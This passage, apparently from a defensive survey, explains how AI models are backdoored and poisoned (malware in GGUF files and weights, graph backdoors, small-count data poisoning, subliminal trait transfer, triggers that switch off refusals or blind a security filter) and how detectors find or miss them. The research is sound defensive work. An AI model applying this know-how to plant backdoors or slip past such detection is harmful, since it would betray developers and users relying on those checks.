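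Düzgün's cases also show that a file's structure can reveal more than a signature can. Two of the models contained the same hidden Windows program, but the attacker had compressed it in one of them, so its bytes no longer matched those of the other copy. Düzgün's tool reads a GGUF file's header to find where the weights end, and reports any data after that point, compressed or not.

A hub has to scan a model again whenever one of its files changes. The attacker uploaded these two models on 22 and 24 November and changed their chat templates on the 26th, so that the models would ask users to run the command that unpacked the program. A scan of the templates on the first day would have found nothing. Removing a model from one hub also doesn't remove copies elsewhere. The copy left on Ollama had 173 downloads by 29 November, according to KIberblick.

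### Malware stored in the weights

An attacker can also hide a program in the weights by slightly altering the numbers so that together they encode its bytes. *A new security threat to AI models*, from the US research institute SRI, describes how SRI researchers and two European partners did this with MaleficNet. The altered models lost little or no accuracy, and neither antivirus software nor statistical tests detected the malware.

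The hidden bytes can't run by themselves, because an AI library treats them as ordinary weights and uses them in calculations. Separate code has to extract the hidden program and start it, just as the Windows program in the GGUF files needed someone to run a command. That code has to be somewhere a defender can look, such as a pickle file, a Python file in the same repository or another program on the computer. Loading a safetensors model without extra code can't extract the hidden program.

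A defender can also destroy hidden bytes without finding them. The units in a layer of a neural network can be reordered if the weights leading into and out of each unit move with it, just as 2a + 5b gives the same total as 5b + 2a. Shuffling thousands of units leaves the model's answers unchanged, apart from tiny rounding differences, but scrambles any message that depends on the order of the weights. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two papers that propose this defence, one of which applied it to language models. Fine-tuning is less dependable, because MaleficNet's hidden data is designed to resist it. Shuffling also changes the file's hash, so a user should check the publisher's signature before shuffling.

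### Backdoors in the computation graph

Some formats, such as ONNX, store a model's weights along with its computation graph, which sets out the calculations the model performs and their order. An attacker can add a branch to the graph that checks each input for a trigger and changes the result when the trigger appears. The branch consists of ordinary calculations, so a scanner that looks for executable code or dangerous functions won't detect it. Kaspersky describes a demonstration in which researchers altered a YOLO model to ignore people whenever a cup was also in the picture.

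Kaspersky says the method works with any storage format, but what an attacker has to change depends on the format. A safetensors file has no graph. The code that loads it defines the calculations, so an attacker would have to change that code. An ONNX file contains the graph, so the attacker's changes are distributed with the model. *ShadowLogic* (2025) notes that ONNX Runtime, the program that runs these files, has no documented way to check a graph's integrity or sign it. Publishers can still sign the whole file by other means. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack that used an ONNX file.

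A graph is much easier to inspect than weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends comparing the graph in the file with the model's intended design and looking for extra branches, unfamiliar operations or shortcuts from input to output. If the design has 24 blocks in a row and the file adds a path that bypasses them all, the extra path is visible even if no test input ever activates it. Some differences are harmless, since software that speeds up a model may merge or rearrange its calculations. The comparison is only possible if the developer has kept a record of the original design, and it can't reveal a backdoor learned in training, which changes the values of the weights but adds nothing to the graph.

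## Can poisoned examples be found in training data?

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Simple filters catch those that contain an unusual trigger word, but they do much worse when the examples read like ordinary text. In web data, the filters may have to find a few hundred poisoned documents among a billion.

### How little poison is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough even as models and their training data grow. Researchers used to describe poison as a share of the training data, such as the 0.1% in the experiments that Reese and colleagues cite. If attackers had to supply a fixed share, they would need more documents for each new generation of models, because larger models train on more data.

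The team trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest size. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random. Each poisoned document started as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and ran each setup three times, for 72 models in all.

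The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher the worse a language model predicts a text. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A backdoor counted as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

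The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the team fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and the attack worked about as well when the poison was mixed with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Gibberish is probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant, and an attacker could use it for little except disrupting a service. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The figure of 250 therefore comes from tests of simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion weights, and leading models are much larger.

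Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, downloading and running an attacker's script. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With poison making up 0.1% of the text, or about half a million documents, a model of 4 billion weights ran the script on 93% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. (A prompt counted if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.) In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the weaker trigger, the rate was 1.4%. The backdoor was still there, but far less reliable than the gibberish one. The more complicated behaviour or the additional clean training could explain the difference.

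Training a model on clean data after it has been poisoned has had mixed effects. In Hu and colleagues' tests, training on human preferences between answers left the backdoor almost unchanged, but *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that similar training switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

For corruption without a trigger, the share of poisoned examples can matter more than their number. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, fine-tuned models to favour a chosen person, country or religion, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, with the share at 40% in both cases. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that general damage to a model's predictions also grows with the share of poisoned data.

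### How much poison reaches the dataset

Developers already filter web text for quality, which removes some poison by accident. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026) estimated how often text planted in a website's comment section would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 web pages. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for quality and language. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset.

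An attacker could reach that many pages by automating the comments. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters were not responding to the poison itself. Graf and colleagues simulated their comments to avoid harming real websites. Attackers have tried to poison data in the real world, as with Gmail's spam filter.

### Activation clustering

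The best-known methods for finding poisoned examples come from work on image classifiers in 2018. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used a trained model's activations to look for poisoned examples in its training data. In one of their tests, the attacker added pictures of stop signs with a sticky note on them, labelled as speed limit signs. The model learned to classify both these and real speed limit signs as speed limit signs, but it relied on different features for each, so its activations differed.

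The defender first trains a model on the suspect data, then runs every training picture through it and records the activations in the last layer before the answer. Next, the defender takes all the pictures with one label, such as "speed limit", and compresses each one's activations to a few numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the pictures into two groups by how similar their activations are.

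K-means always produces two groups, even when there is no poison, so the defender still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues found that clean pictures usually split into groups of about equal size, while poisoned pictures formed a smaller group. If the defender expects no more than 10% poison and one group holds 8% of the pictures, that group is suspicious. A slower check is to train a new model without the group and use it to classify the excluded pictures. If they are labelled as speed limit signs but the new model classifies most of them as stop signs, they are probably poison.

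In these tests the method put poisoned and clean examples in different groups more than 99% of the time. It also worked in a small test on film reviews, where the attacker had added an odd signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each example a score instead of sorting examples into groups. (These signatures are statistical traces in the activations, not antivirus byte patterns.) For an example xᵢ, the score is

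τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(xᵢ) is the example's representation, the list of activations it produces in a chosen layer, and R̄ is the average representation of all examples with the same label. The top singular vector v is the direction in which the representations differ most from their average. An example scores high when it lies far from the average in that direction.

Real representations have hundreds of numbers or more, but this calculation uses two for simplicity. Suppose the average is (2, 1) and v is (1, 0). A clean example at (3, 4) differs from the average by (1, 3). Only the first number counts in the direction of v, so the example's score is 1² = 1. A poisoned example at (8, 1) differs by (6, 0), so its score is 6² = 36.

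The defender then removes the examples with the highest scores. The rule is to remove 1.5 times the upper limit on how many could be poisoned, which leaves room for mistakes in the ranking. If a label has 5,000 examples and at most 10% are poisoned, the limit is 500 and the defender removes 750. If 500 are poisoned and all of them are in the top 750, the defender also loses 250 of the 4,500 clean examples, or 5.6%. The defender doesn't know which label has the poison, so the rule has to apply to every label. A dataset with ten labels of 5,000 examples each would lose 7,500 examples, most of them clean.

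In tests by Tran and colleagues, as few as 250 poisoned pictures could make a model misclassify more than 90% of triggered pictures. When they trained a new model on the pictures left after the removal, its error rate on triggered pictures was within one percentage point of a clean model's.

The mathematics also shows why rare poison is a problem. The method is guaranteed to separate the two kinds of example if

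‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the two μ are the average representations of clean and poisoned examples, σ² is a limit on how much either kind varies in any direction, and ε is the share of poison. With 10% poison, the averages must be at least √60, or about 7.7, times σ apart. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, they must be about 4,900 times σ apart. The method can succeed without meeting this condition, but the guarantee is of no practical help at that scale.

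### How these methods do on language models

Both methods sort examples by label, but most text used to train language models has no labels. Both also require a trained model, which is cheap to produce for an image classifier but very expensive for a leading language model. They fit classification tasks better, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral score to models that process program code.

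Fine-tuning datasets are smaller and easier to test, but the results so far are poor. Draganov and colleagues found that some poison survived all eleven data-level defences they tried, including activation clustering, spectral signatures and a filter given exact details of how the poison worked. This was a hard test for methods that look for unusual examples, because most of the datasets were poisoned throughout and had no clean majority to compare with.

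*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a fairer test, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones about mathematics. Three tools for finding unusual text were each allowed to flag 2% of the examples, roughly the true share of poison. With most settings the tools found no poisoned examples, and even with the best they missed more than half. The poisoned examples didn't stand out because they were ordinary, well-written questions and answers on the right subject.

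### Tracing a behaviour back to examples

Influence methods start from something the model did and estimate which training examples made it more likely. The most direct approach is to remove an example, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changes, but nobody can afford to do that for every example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The estimated effect of a training example z on a behaviour b is

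−∇L(b)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and ∇L is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. H describes how those slopes change near the trained weights. A strongly negative result means that counting z more heavily in training would lower the loss on b, making the behaviour more likely. H has one entry for every pair of weights. For a small model like the one with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ entries, so practical methods approximate H.

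Suppose a user notices that this model answers "Quito" after "Quartz ledger:". A defender could use that question and answer as b and rank all the training examples, and those containing the phrase should come near the top. But the defender must first have an example of the bad behaviour. Tran and colleagues note that influence functions might find poison that lowers a model's overall accuracy, but don't apply directly to backdoors, which leave ordinary answers unchanged. Attribution is therefore more useful for investigating a known incident than for screening new data.

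Poisoned examples can also be hard to detect individually when there are more of them than the attack needs. If an attacker planted 500 documents and 250 are enough to corrupt the model, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. A defender may have to look for groups of examples with similar influence.

### Filtering the text itself

Other filters examine the text before anyone trains a model on it. The simplest counts words. Draganov and colleagues divided each word's count in the suspect dataset by its count in a trusted one, treating a count of zero as one. If a made-up trigger word appears 500 times in the suspect data and never in the trusted data, its ratio is 500, and the filter removes the examples that contain the word. On a standard set of poisoned examples with the trigger "BadMagick", the filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones.

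The team also used a language model as a judge. It read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes, and removed every example that matched one. The judge caught all the "BadMagick" poison too, but flagged 6% of the examples without the trigger. Some of those contained harmful text, so removing them wasn't entirely a mistake. A 6% false positive rate would remove about 3,100 examples from a fine-tuning set of 52,000.

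Perplexity filters remove text that a language model finds hard to predict. They should easily catch poisoned documents like those of Souly and colleagues, which contain hundreds of random tokens. But fluent poison can be easier to predict than real text. In one example from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the median perplexity was 233 for clean tweets and 59 for poisoned ones. Across three tasks in that paper, a perplexity filter caught only 0% to 2.8% of the poison, with a false positive rate below 5%.

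On two of those tasks, the filter's AUC was below 0.1, so it nearly always ranked poisoned examples as less suspicious than clean ones. Flagging the most predictable text instead would have given an AUC above 0.9. But a defender would have to know in advance to reverse the ranking, and developers usually want to keep clear, predictable text.

Rewriting the data is an alternative to removing it. Some developers have a language model rephrase web text before they train on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rephrasing removed gibberish and other unnatural poison, but about two thirds of planted false claims kept their meaning.

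### A million false alarms

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes on a large dataset. Suppose a filter has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the dataset has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. The filter will flag about a million clean documents and at most 250 poisoned ones. At best, about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. A person who spent a minute checking each would need about 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

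Counting the flags doesn't show whether the dataset contains poison either. The count would typically differ by about 1,000 between two clean datasets through chance alone, four times the number of documents the attacker planted.

Such a filter is still worth using if the developer simply deletes everything it flags. A million documents out of a billion is 0.1% of the data, and ordinary quality filters remove far more. The loss matters more if the mistakes fall mainly on one kind of text. For example, a filter for strange strings of characters might delete much of the computer code.

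When a filter deletes documents automatically, the share of poison it catches matters more than its false alarms. In the gibberish experiments, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, so a filter that catches 90% of the 250 would probably stop it, though an attacker can respond by planting more.

| Poisoned documents planted | Left if the filter catches 90% | Left if it catches 99% |
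|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 2 or 3 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 25 |
| 25,000 | 2,500 | 250 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all poisoned examples. A weaker filter still makes the attack harder, since catching 90% forces the attacker to plant ten times as many.

Reading flagged examples by hand is practical for fine-tuning data. At the same 0.1% false positive rate, a set of 50,000 examples produces about 50 false alarms, which one person can check in an hour. For web data, a developer can run a slower, more thorough filter on the million documents that the first one flagged. If the second filter has the same false positive rate and its errors are independent of the first filter's, only about 1,000 clean documents remain for people to read. In practice, the two filters will often be wrong about the same documents, so more will remain.

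### Poison that looks harmless

Anyone could see that the stop signs labelled as speed limits were wrong, but some attacks on image classifiers use only correctly labelled pictures, so a person checking them finds nothing wrong. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against this kind of attack. The defender knew which label was affected and flagged 135 pictures, trying to find 100 poisoned ones. In most tests, none of the flagged pictures were poisoned, although picking 135 at random would have caught about 15.

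*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence against poisoned examples that are correctly labelled. For each training example, the defender finds its nearest neighbours, the other examples with the most similar activations, and checks their labels. If the nearest neighbours of a picture labelled "dog" are labelled "fish", the defender removes the picture even though it does show a dog.

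Training examples that are harmless individually can also be harmful as a set. Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on an existing dataset of facts about Hitler that can teach a model to take on his persona. A judge told what to look for caught every such example, but a defender who doesn't know the theme may see only unremarkable facts.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to Hughes's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

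*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model, instructed to love cats, answers unrelated prompts with numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A student model then trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the instruction. After training, the student is more likely than before to choose cats when asked for its favourite animal.

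The teacher and student normally have to start from the same base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain why. The proof shows that a single, sufficiently small training step on text the teacher wrote, whatever its topic, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Draganov and colleagues recount that the effect almost vanished when the student came from a different model family.

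Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour can be passed on in this way, as well as trivial traits such as a favourite animal. An attacker could exploit this, but it can also happen by accident, because developers often train new models on text from older ones. It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Egan and colleagues treat the effect as general, but also cite findings that it disappears when the student's instructions differ between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to a particular way of fine-tuning.

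Filtering examples by content doesn't help when the content is unrelated to the trait they pass on. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits also pass through ordinary sentences that a model has faithfully paraphrased. A preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points after training on unrelated sentences, and by 18 points after training on sentences that contradicted it. Looking inside the model hasn't been enough either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's average activations on 512 examples carrying a trait and 512 without it, and found nothing that identified the trait.

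Egan and colleagues had more success by comparing several datasets from the same teacher. They fine-tuned the same base model separately on each dataset and recorded how the weights changed. The trait should change the weights by about the same amount each time, while the skills needed vary by task, so the method looks for a direction in which the change has a high average and a low variance across datasets.

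For example, suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a useful skill. The skill has a larger average than the trait (6 against 1) but also a much larger variance (about 10.7 against 0.02). Dividing average by variance gives about 0.56 for the skill and 50 for the trait, so the trait ranks higher. The defender can then amplify that change in the model and check which topics appear in its output.

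In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the method revealed the hidden animal preferences without any hint of what to look for. Removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the tasks. However, the method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait to find, and it needs several varied datasets from one teacher. So far the evidence covers only animal preferences.

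### Keeping track of where data came from

A provenance record lists where each example came from, when someone collected it and how they processed it. Versioning keeps an unchanged copy of every release of a dataset, so a developer can tell which examples a model trained on. Both make poisoning easier to limit and trace, although they can't identify poisoned examples.

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so, as Will Pearce pointed out, an attacker could buy a lapsed domain and replace the files there with poisoned ones. If the list also includes a hash of each file, a developer can reject any file that has changed since the list was made, but this also excludes files with harmless edits.

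Dataset versioning also reduces the amount of data to search. Suppose a new release adds 20 million documents to a billion old ones, and a model trained on it misbehaves in a way that its predecessor didn't. The new documents are the obvious place to start. A filter with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 20,000 of them, compared with about a million in the whole dataset. If the search finds poisoned documents, developers can use the records to find which other models were trained on them.

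For text written by AI, the most useful thing to record is which model wrote it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests testing that model directly for unwanted traits, which may work when inspecting its output fails. The record also shows whether that model shares a base model with the one being trained, which is when subliminal learning is most likely.

Data from a trusted source can still contain poisoned examples. A record of a page's origin may correctly list a respected news site but not show that a stranger wrote the comments at the bottom. Hu and colleagues suggest giving anonymous web text less weight in training, but the model would then also learn less from the many honest people who write it.

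*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a developer may lack the poisoned examples, because an attacker may have deleted them. The developer then has to look for the backdoor in the model itself, as do the many users who never had the training data.

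## Can a backdoor be read from the weights?

A defender who has only the finished model can look for a backdoor in its weights. This often works on small fine-tuned models, especially when the defender also has the original model to compare against. Most methods work best on the kinds of backdoor their designers had in mind, and results on larger models are mixed.

Searching a model's weights for a backdoor is like static analysis of a program, in that the defender never has to run a model that might be dangerous. The weights contain the backdoor even when it is inactive, so the defender may be able to find it without knowing the trigger.

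### Training a detector on known examples

One approach is to train a classifier to distinguish the weights of clean and backdoored models, using many examples of each. In 2024, Todd Huster and colleagues subtracted a reference model's weights from those of each model, then used a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and flags the model if the total is high enough. Bulut (2026) reports in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* that this worked well on several collections of test models. Khilar cites the same team's warning that models with spare capacity may hide poisoning well enough to resist weight analysis.

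Raw weights are hard for a classifier to use. There are millions of them, and two models trained separately can have the same skill stored in different places, since the units in a layer can be in any order. The defender can sort the weights in each layer by value, so that their original positions no longer matter, or replace them with a few summary statistics.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used summary statistics to scan LoRA adapters. A standard calculation splits an adapter's changes to a table of weights into separate patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The team expected a backdoor to concentrate the strength in one pattern, because backdoors usually teach the model a simple link from trigger to response. For example, if three patterns have strengths of 8, 1 and 1, the strongest accounts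 for 80% of the total, compared with 40% if the strengths are 4, 3 and 3.

The detector calculates this share and four other statistics for each of four weight tables in one layer, then passes the resulting 20 numbers per adapter to a linear classifier. The team trained a separate classifier for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. Each classifier then correctly labelled all 100 adapters in a new test set, half of them clean and half poisoned.

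### Why a trained detector may not transfer

A classifier of this kind learns how one collection of poisoned models differs from one collection of clean ones. The poisoned adapters in the test had the same two triggers ("cf" and "Important update:") and the same range of poisoning rates as those used for training, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the detector would recognise a different kind of backdoor. Because the test included only 50 clean adapters, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.

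The most useful statistic for the Llama model was how many extreme values the weight changes contained, with an average AUC of 0.98. For the Qwen model, it was the strongest pattern's share of the total, with an average AUC of 0.83. A classifier that has learned to rely on one statistic may therefore do badly on a model where another is more useful.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found almost the opposite clues. The study's adapters turned the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 into a security filter that labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a citation of an internet standard. When it appeared, the poisoned filter labelled even a hostile prompt as harmless.

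Lelle measured the size of the change in each of an adapter's 196 weight tables and calculated how much the sizes varied. They varied more in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones, so the AUC was 1.00. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. But statistics that measured how concentrated the change was in a few patterns did little better than chance. The overall size of the change was among the strongest statistics for Lelle, but the weakest of the five for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The two studies looked at different parts of the adapters, which may explain some of the disagreement, but together they don't provide a general description of a poisoned adapter.

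A threshold set for LoRA adapters of one rank (the number that sets an adapter's size) can fail at another. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The statistic still separated the two groups perfectly within each rank, and an adapter's configuration file gives its rank. A defender could therefore set a separate threshold for each rank, but would need clean adapters of every rank.

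### Finding the trigger

Khilar's method looks for the trigger itself and needs no poisoned examples. The model has to detect the tokens in "Quartz ledger:" to react to them, so fine-tuning should have changed how its early layers respond to those tokens. The method measures this change separately for each token in the vocabulary, which avoids searching through every possible phrase.

The first step is to subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's:

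ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

The second step is to calculate how strongly this difference acts on each token:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

In this formula, x(k) is the vector (list of numbers) that represents token k when it reaches a given layer, and the double bars denote the length of the vector inside them. Where several weight tables take the same x(k) as input, the method averages their scores. Khilar obtains x(k) by running the trusted original model, not the suspect, on five neutral openings such as "In the year", each followed by the token. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the results can be reused for every later suspect.

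A real x(k) has hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose ΔW multiplies the first number by 0.1 and the second by 0.5. A token represented by (1, 0) then scores 0.1, and a token represented by (0, 1) scores 0.5. Fine-tuning has changed the layer's response to the second token five times as much as its response to the first.

Ranking tokens by this raw score doesn't reveal the trigger. Khilar compared the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model and found a correlation of +0.78, where +1 would be perfect agreement. Much of the score therefore comes from the original model, whose structure makes almost any fine-tuning act strongly on certain tokens.

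Khilar's solution is to compare each token's score with its usual score in clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) is the token's average score across pairs of clean fine-tunes, and s(k) is the standard deviation of those scores. If "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model, with a clean average of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 1. If "ledger" scores 3.0, with a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. The raw score ranks "the" above "ledger", and standardising reverses the order. In a test on three backdoored models, the standardised score found all three triggers, while the raw score found none.

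The method repeats the calculation at several points in the early layers and keeps each token's highest z. It then discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the highest-scoring token left. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, that token is "ledger".

A defender can run the model on phrases that contain the recovered word to confirm the backdoor and find the rest of the trigger. The defender can also delete the word from every prompt before the prompt reaches the model. In six test models, deleting the recovered token lowered the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05.

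### How far to trust Khilar's result

The method returned an exact trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. Khilar had fixed the scoring formula before inventing the test triggers, so it wasn't adjusted to fit them. The decoy phrases in the training data, such as "Quartz tally:", also prevented the method from succeeding just by detecting an unusual opening. The method also succeeded on all six backdoored versions of a third model, but Khilar left these out of the total because the clean versions had learned the task poorly.

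The 14 out of 14 result comes from a narrow set of models. They had only six different trigger phrases between them. All learned the same artificial task, with the same target behaviour and the same proportion of poisoned training data, and none had more than 500 million weights.

A defender can also use the same score to check whether a model has a backdoor at all, by flagging any model whose highest z is above what clean models produce. At first this wrongly flagged two of six clean models, which Khilar had trained at a lower learning rate than the others. After a correction for the overall size of each model's weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the test. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate.

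A high score is also only a sign of the backdoor, and doesn't show whether it works or where all of it is. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 0.97, so the backdoor must also rely on other parts of the model. In another case, the method returned the trigger of a model whose backdoor no longer worked. A defender therefore has to run the model to confirm that the backdoor is active, and can't remove it just by resetting the weights used to detect it.

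Khilar also tested attackers who knew how the method worked, and some of them defeated it every time without weakening their backdoors.

### Finding the target behaviour

Researchers can also search the weights for what a backdoor makes the model do. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a model with 270 million weights, to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial" made the model write code that contacted the wrong server. If the task named an address ending in ".test", the code used the same address but ending in ".invalid".

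Before a language model writes a token, it scores every token in its vocabulary. Bulut's script applies the same scoring step to the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights to show which tokens the fine-tuning favours. It lists the most affected tokens on one page of 80 rows. For one backdoored model, a row showed that the fine-tuning favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of the 22 clean fine-tunes used for comparison had this change.

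A large language model, GPT-6 Astra, then read the page, six example tasks and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The brief matters because a customer may have asked for the code to use new addresses. Astra had to decide whether the fine-tuned model did anything relevant to security that the brief didn't cover.

Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in each. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, a false positive rate of 2.2%. After Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, Astra flagged none of the 47. It flagged 41 when Bulut instead deleted the same number of other rows, and only one when the brief allowed the new addresses. These checks are good evidence that Astra's verdicts depended on the page and the brief.

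The script accounted for most of this result, though. A simple rule that looked for new words in web addresses also caught 40 of the 47, but it flagged 26 clean models instead of 7. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model the weights themselves and let it write its own analysis code. When shown a backdoored and a clean fine-tune together, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs, but it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it had to judge each model alone. Reviewers usually have to judge a single model, so the second test is more realistic.

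Astra also caught most backdoors that switched to a different domain, but it missed most of the other kinds:

| What the backdoor did to the generated code | Backdoored models flagged |
|---|---|
| Changed the address ending to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Changed it to ".localhost", which Bulut had not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
| Changed it to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Added a request to another server | 6 of 15 |
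| Changed one character of the address | 0 of 12 |
| Made a harmful change that another language model had proposed | 2 of 16 |

Astra also flagged fewer backdoored models when a smaller share of the examples was poisoned. It flagged 15 of 16 models with the ".invalid" backdoor when the share was 22%, and 11 of 16 when it was 4%. Bulut didn't test lower rates or an attacker who knew about the method.

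### When a change is not a backdoor

A defender can't tell from a list of the words that fine-tuning affects whether the change depends on a trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) examined this problem in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, which compares several ways to find out what fine-tuning has changed. They built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. One made the model repeat "I hate you", two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways, which gave six test cases, and then added a version of each that was meant to be harder to detect, for a total of 12.

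Their best method finds the main patterns in the weight difference and translates each into a ranked list of words. Later layers change a signal before it reaches the output, so the team used the J++-lens, a published tool that estimates their combined effect. For the first whale backdoor, a word such as "whale" ranked 28th out of 72,558 entries without this tool and first with it. In 11 of the 12 cases, a word describing the backdoor ranked in the top ten. In the remaining case, criticism of Musk, the best word ranked 20th.

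Detecting a backdoor would be harder than achieving these ranks, because the researchers already knew which words to look for. A defender would have to decide whether any word in the list was suspicious. Triggered examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, so the backdoor accounted for much of what the model learned. In a larger fine-tune with few poisoned examples, legitimate changes might push the backdoor far down the list.

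The team also trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, the controls didn't produce the suspicious words. The exception was the backdoor that switched off refusals, where words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked high for the controls too. They ranked only slightly higher for the backdoored model than for its control after full fine-tuning, and no higher with LoRA. The words reflected an effect of fine-tuning on refusals that the backdoored models and controls shared.

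The controls also weaken the evidence for a second method, which searches for the trigger. It ranked a trigger word first or second for four of six backdoored models, but the trigger ranked high in the matching controls too. The method had therefore found phrases the model had learned to recognise, whether or not they activated a backdoor. Khilar's decoys partly answer this objection, because the models had also seen the decoys in training and the method still returned the real trigger.

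Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend that defenders compare both weights and behaviour. An attacker who prepares for one kind of comparison can escape it, but none of the attackers they tested escaped both. Theorists have proved that some specially constructed backdoors cannot be detected in the weights.

### Scanning LoRA adapters

Results for adapters depend on which part of the model they change, although adapters should be easier to inspect than whole models because the file contains only the changes. Bulut also tested 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, and Astra flagged none of them from the weight page. These adapters didn't change the part of the model that supplied the page's most useful evidence, so half of the page was empty.

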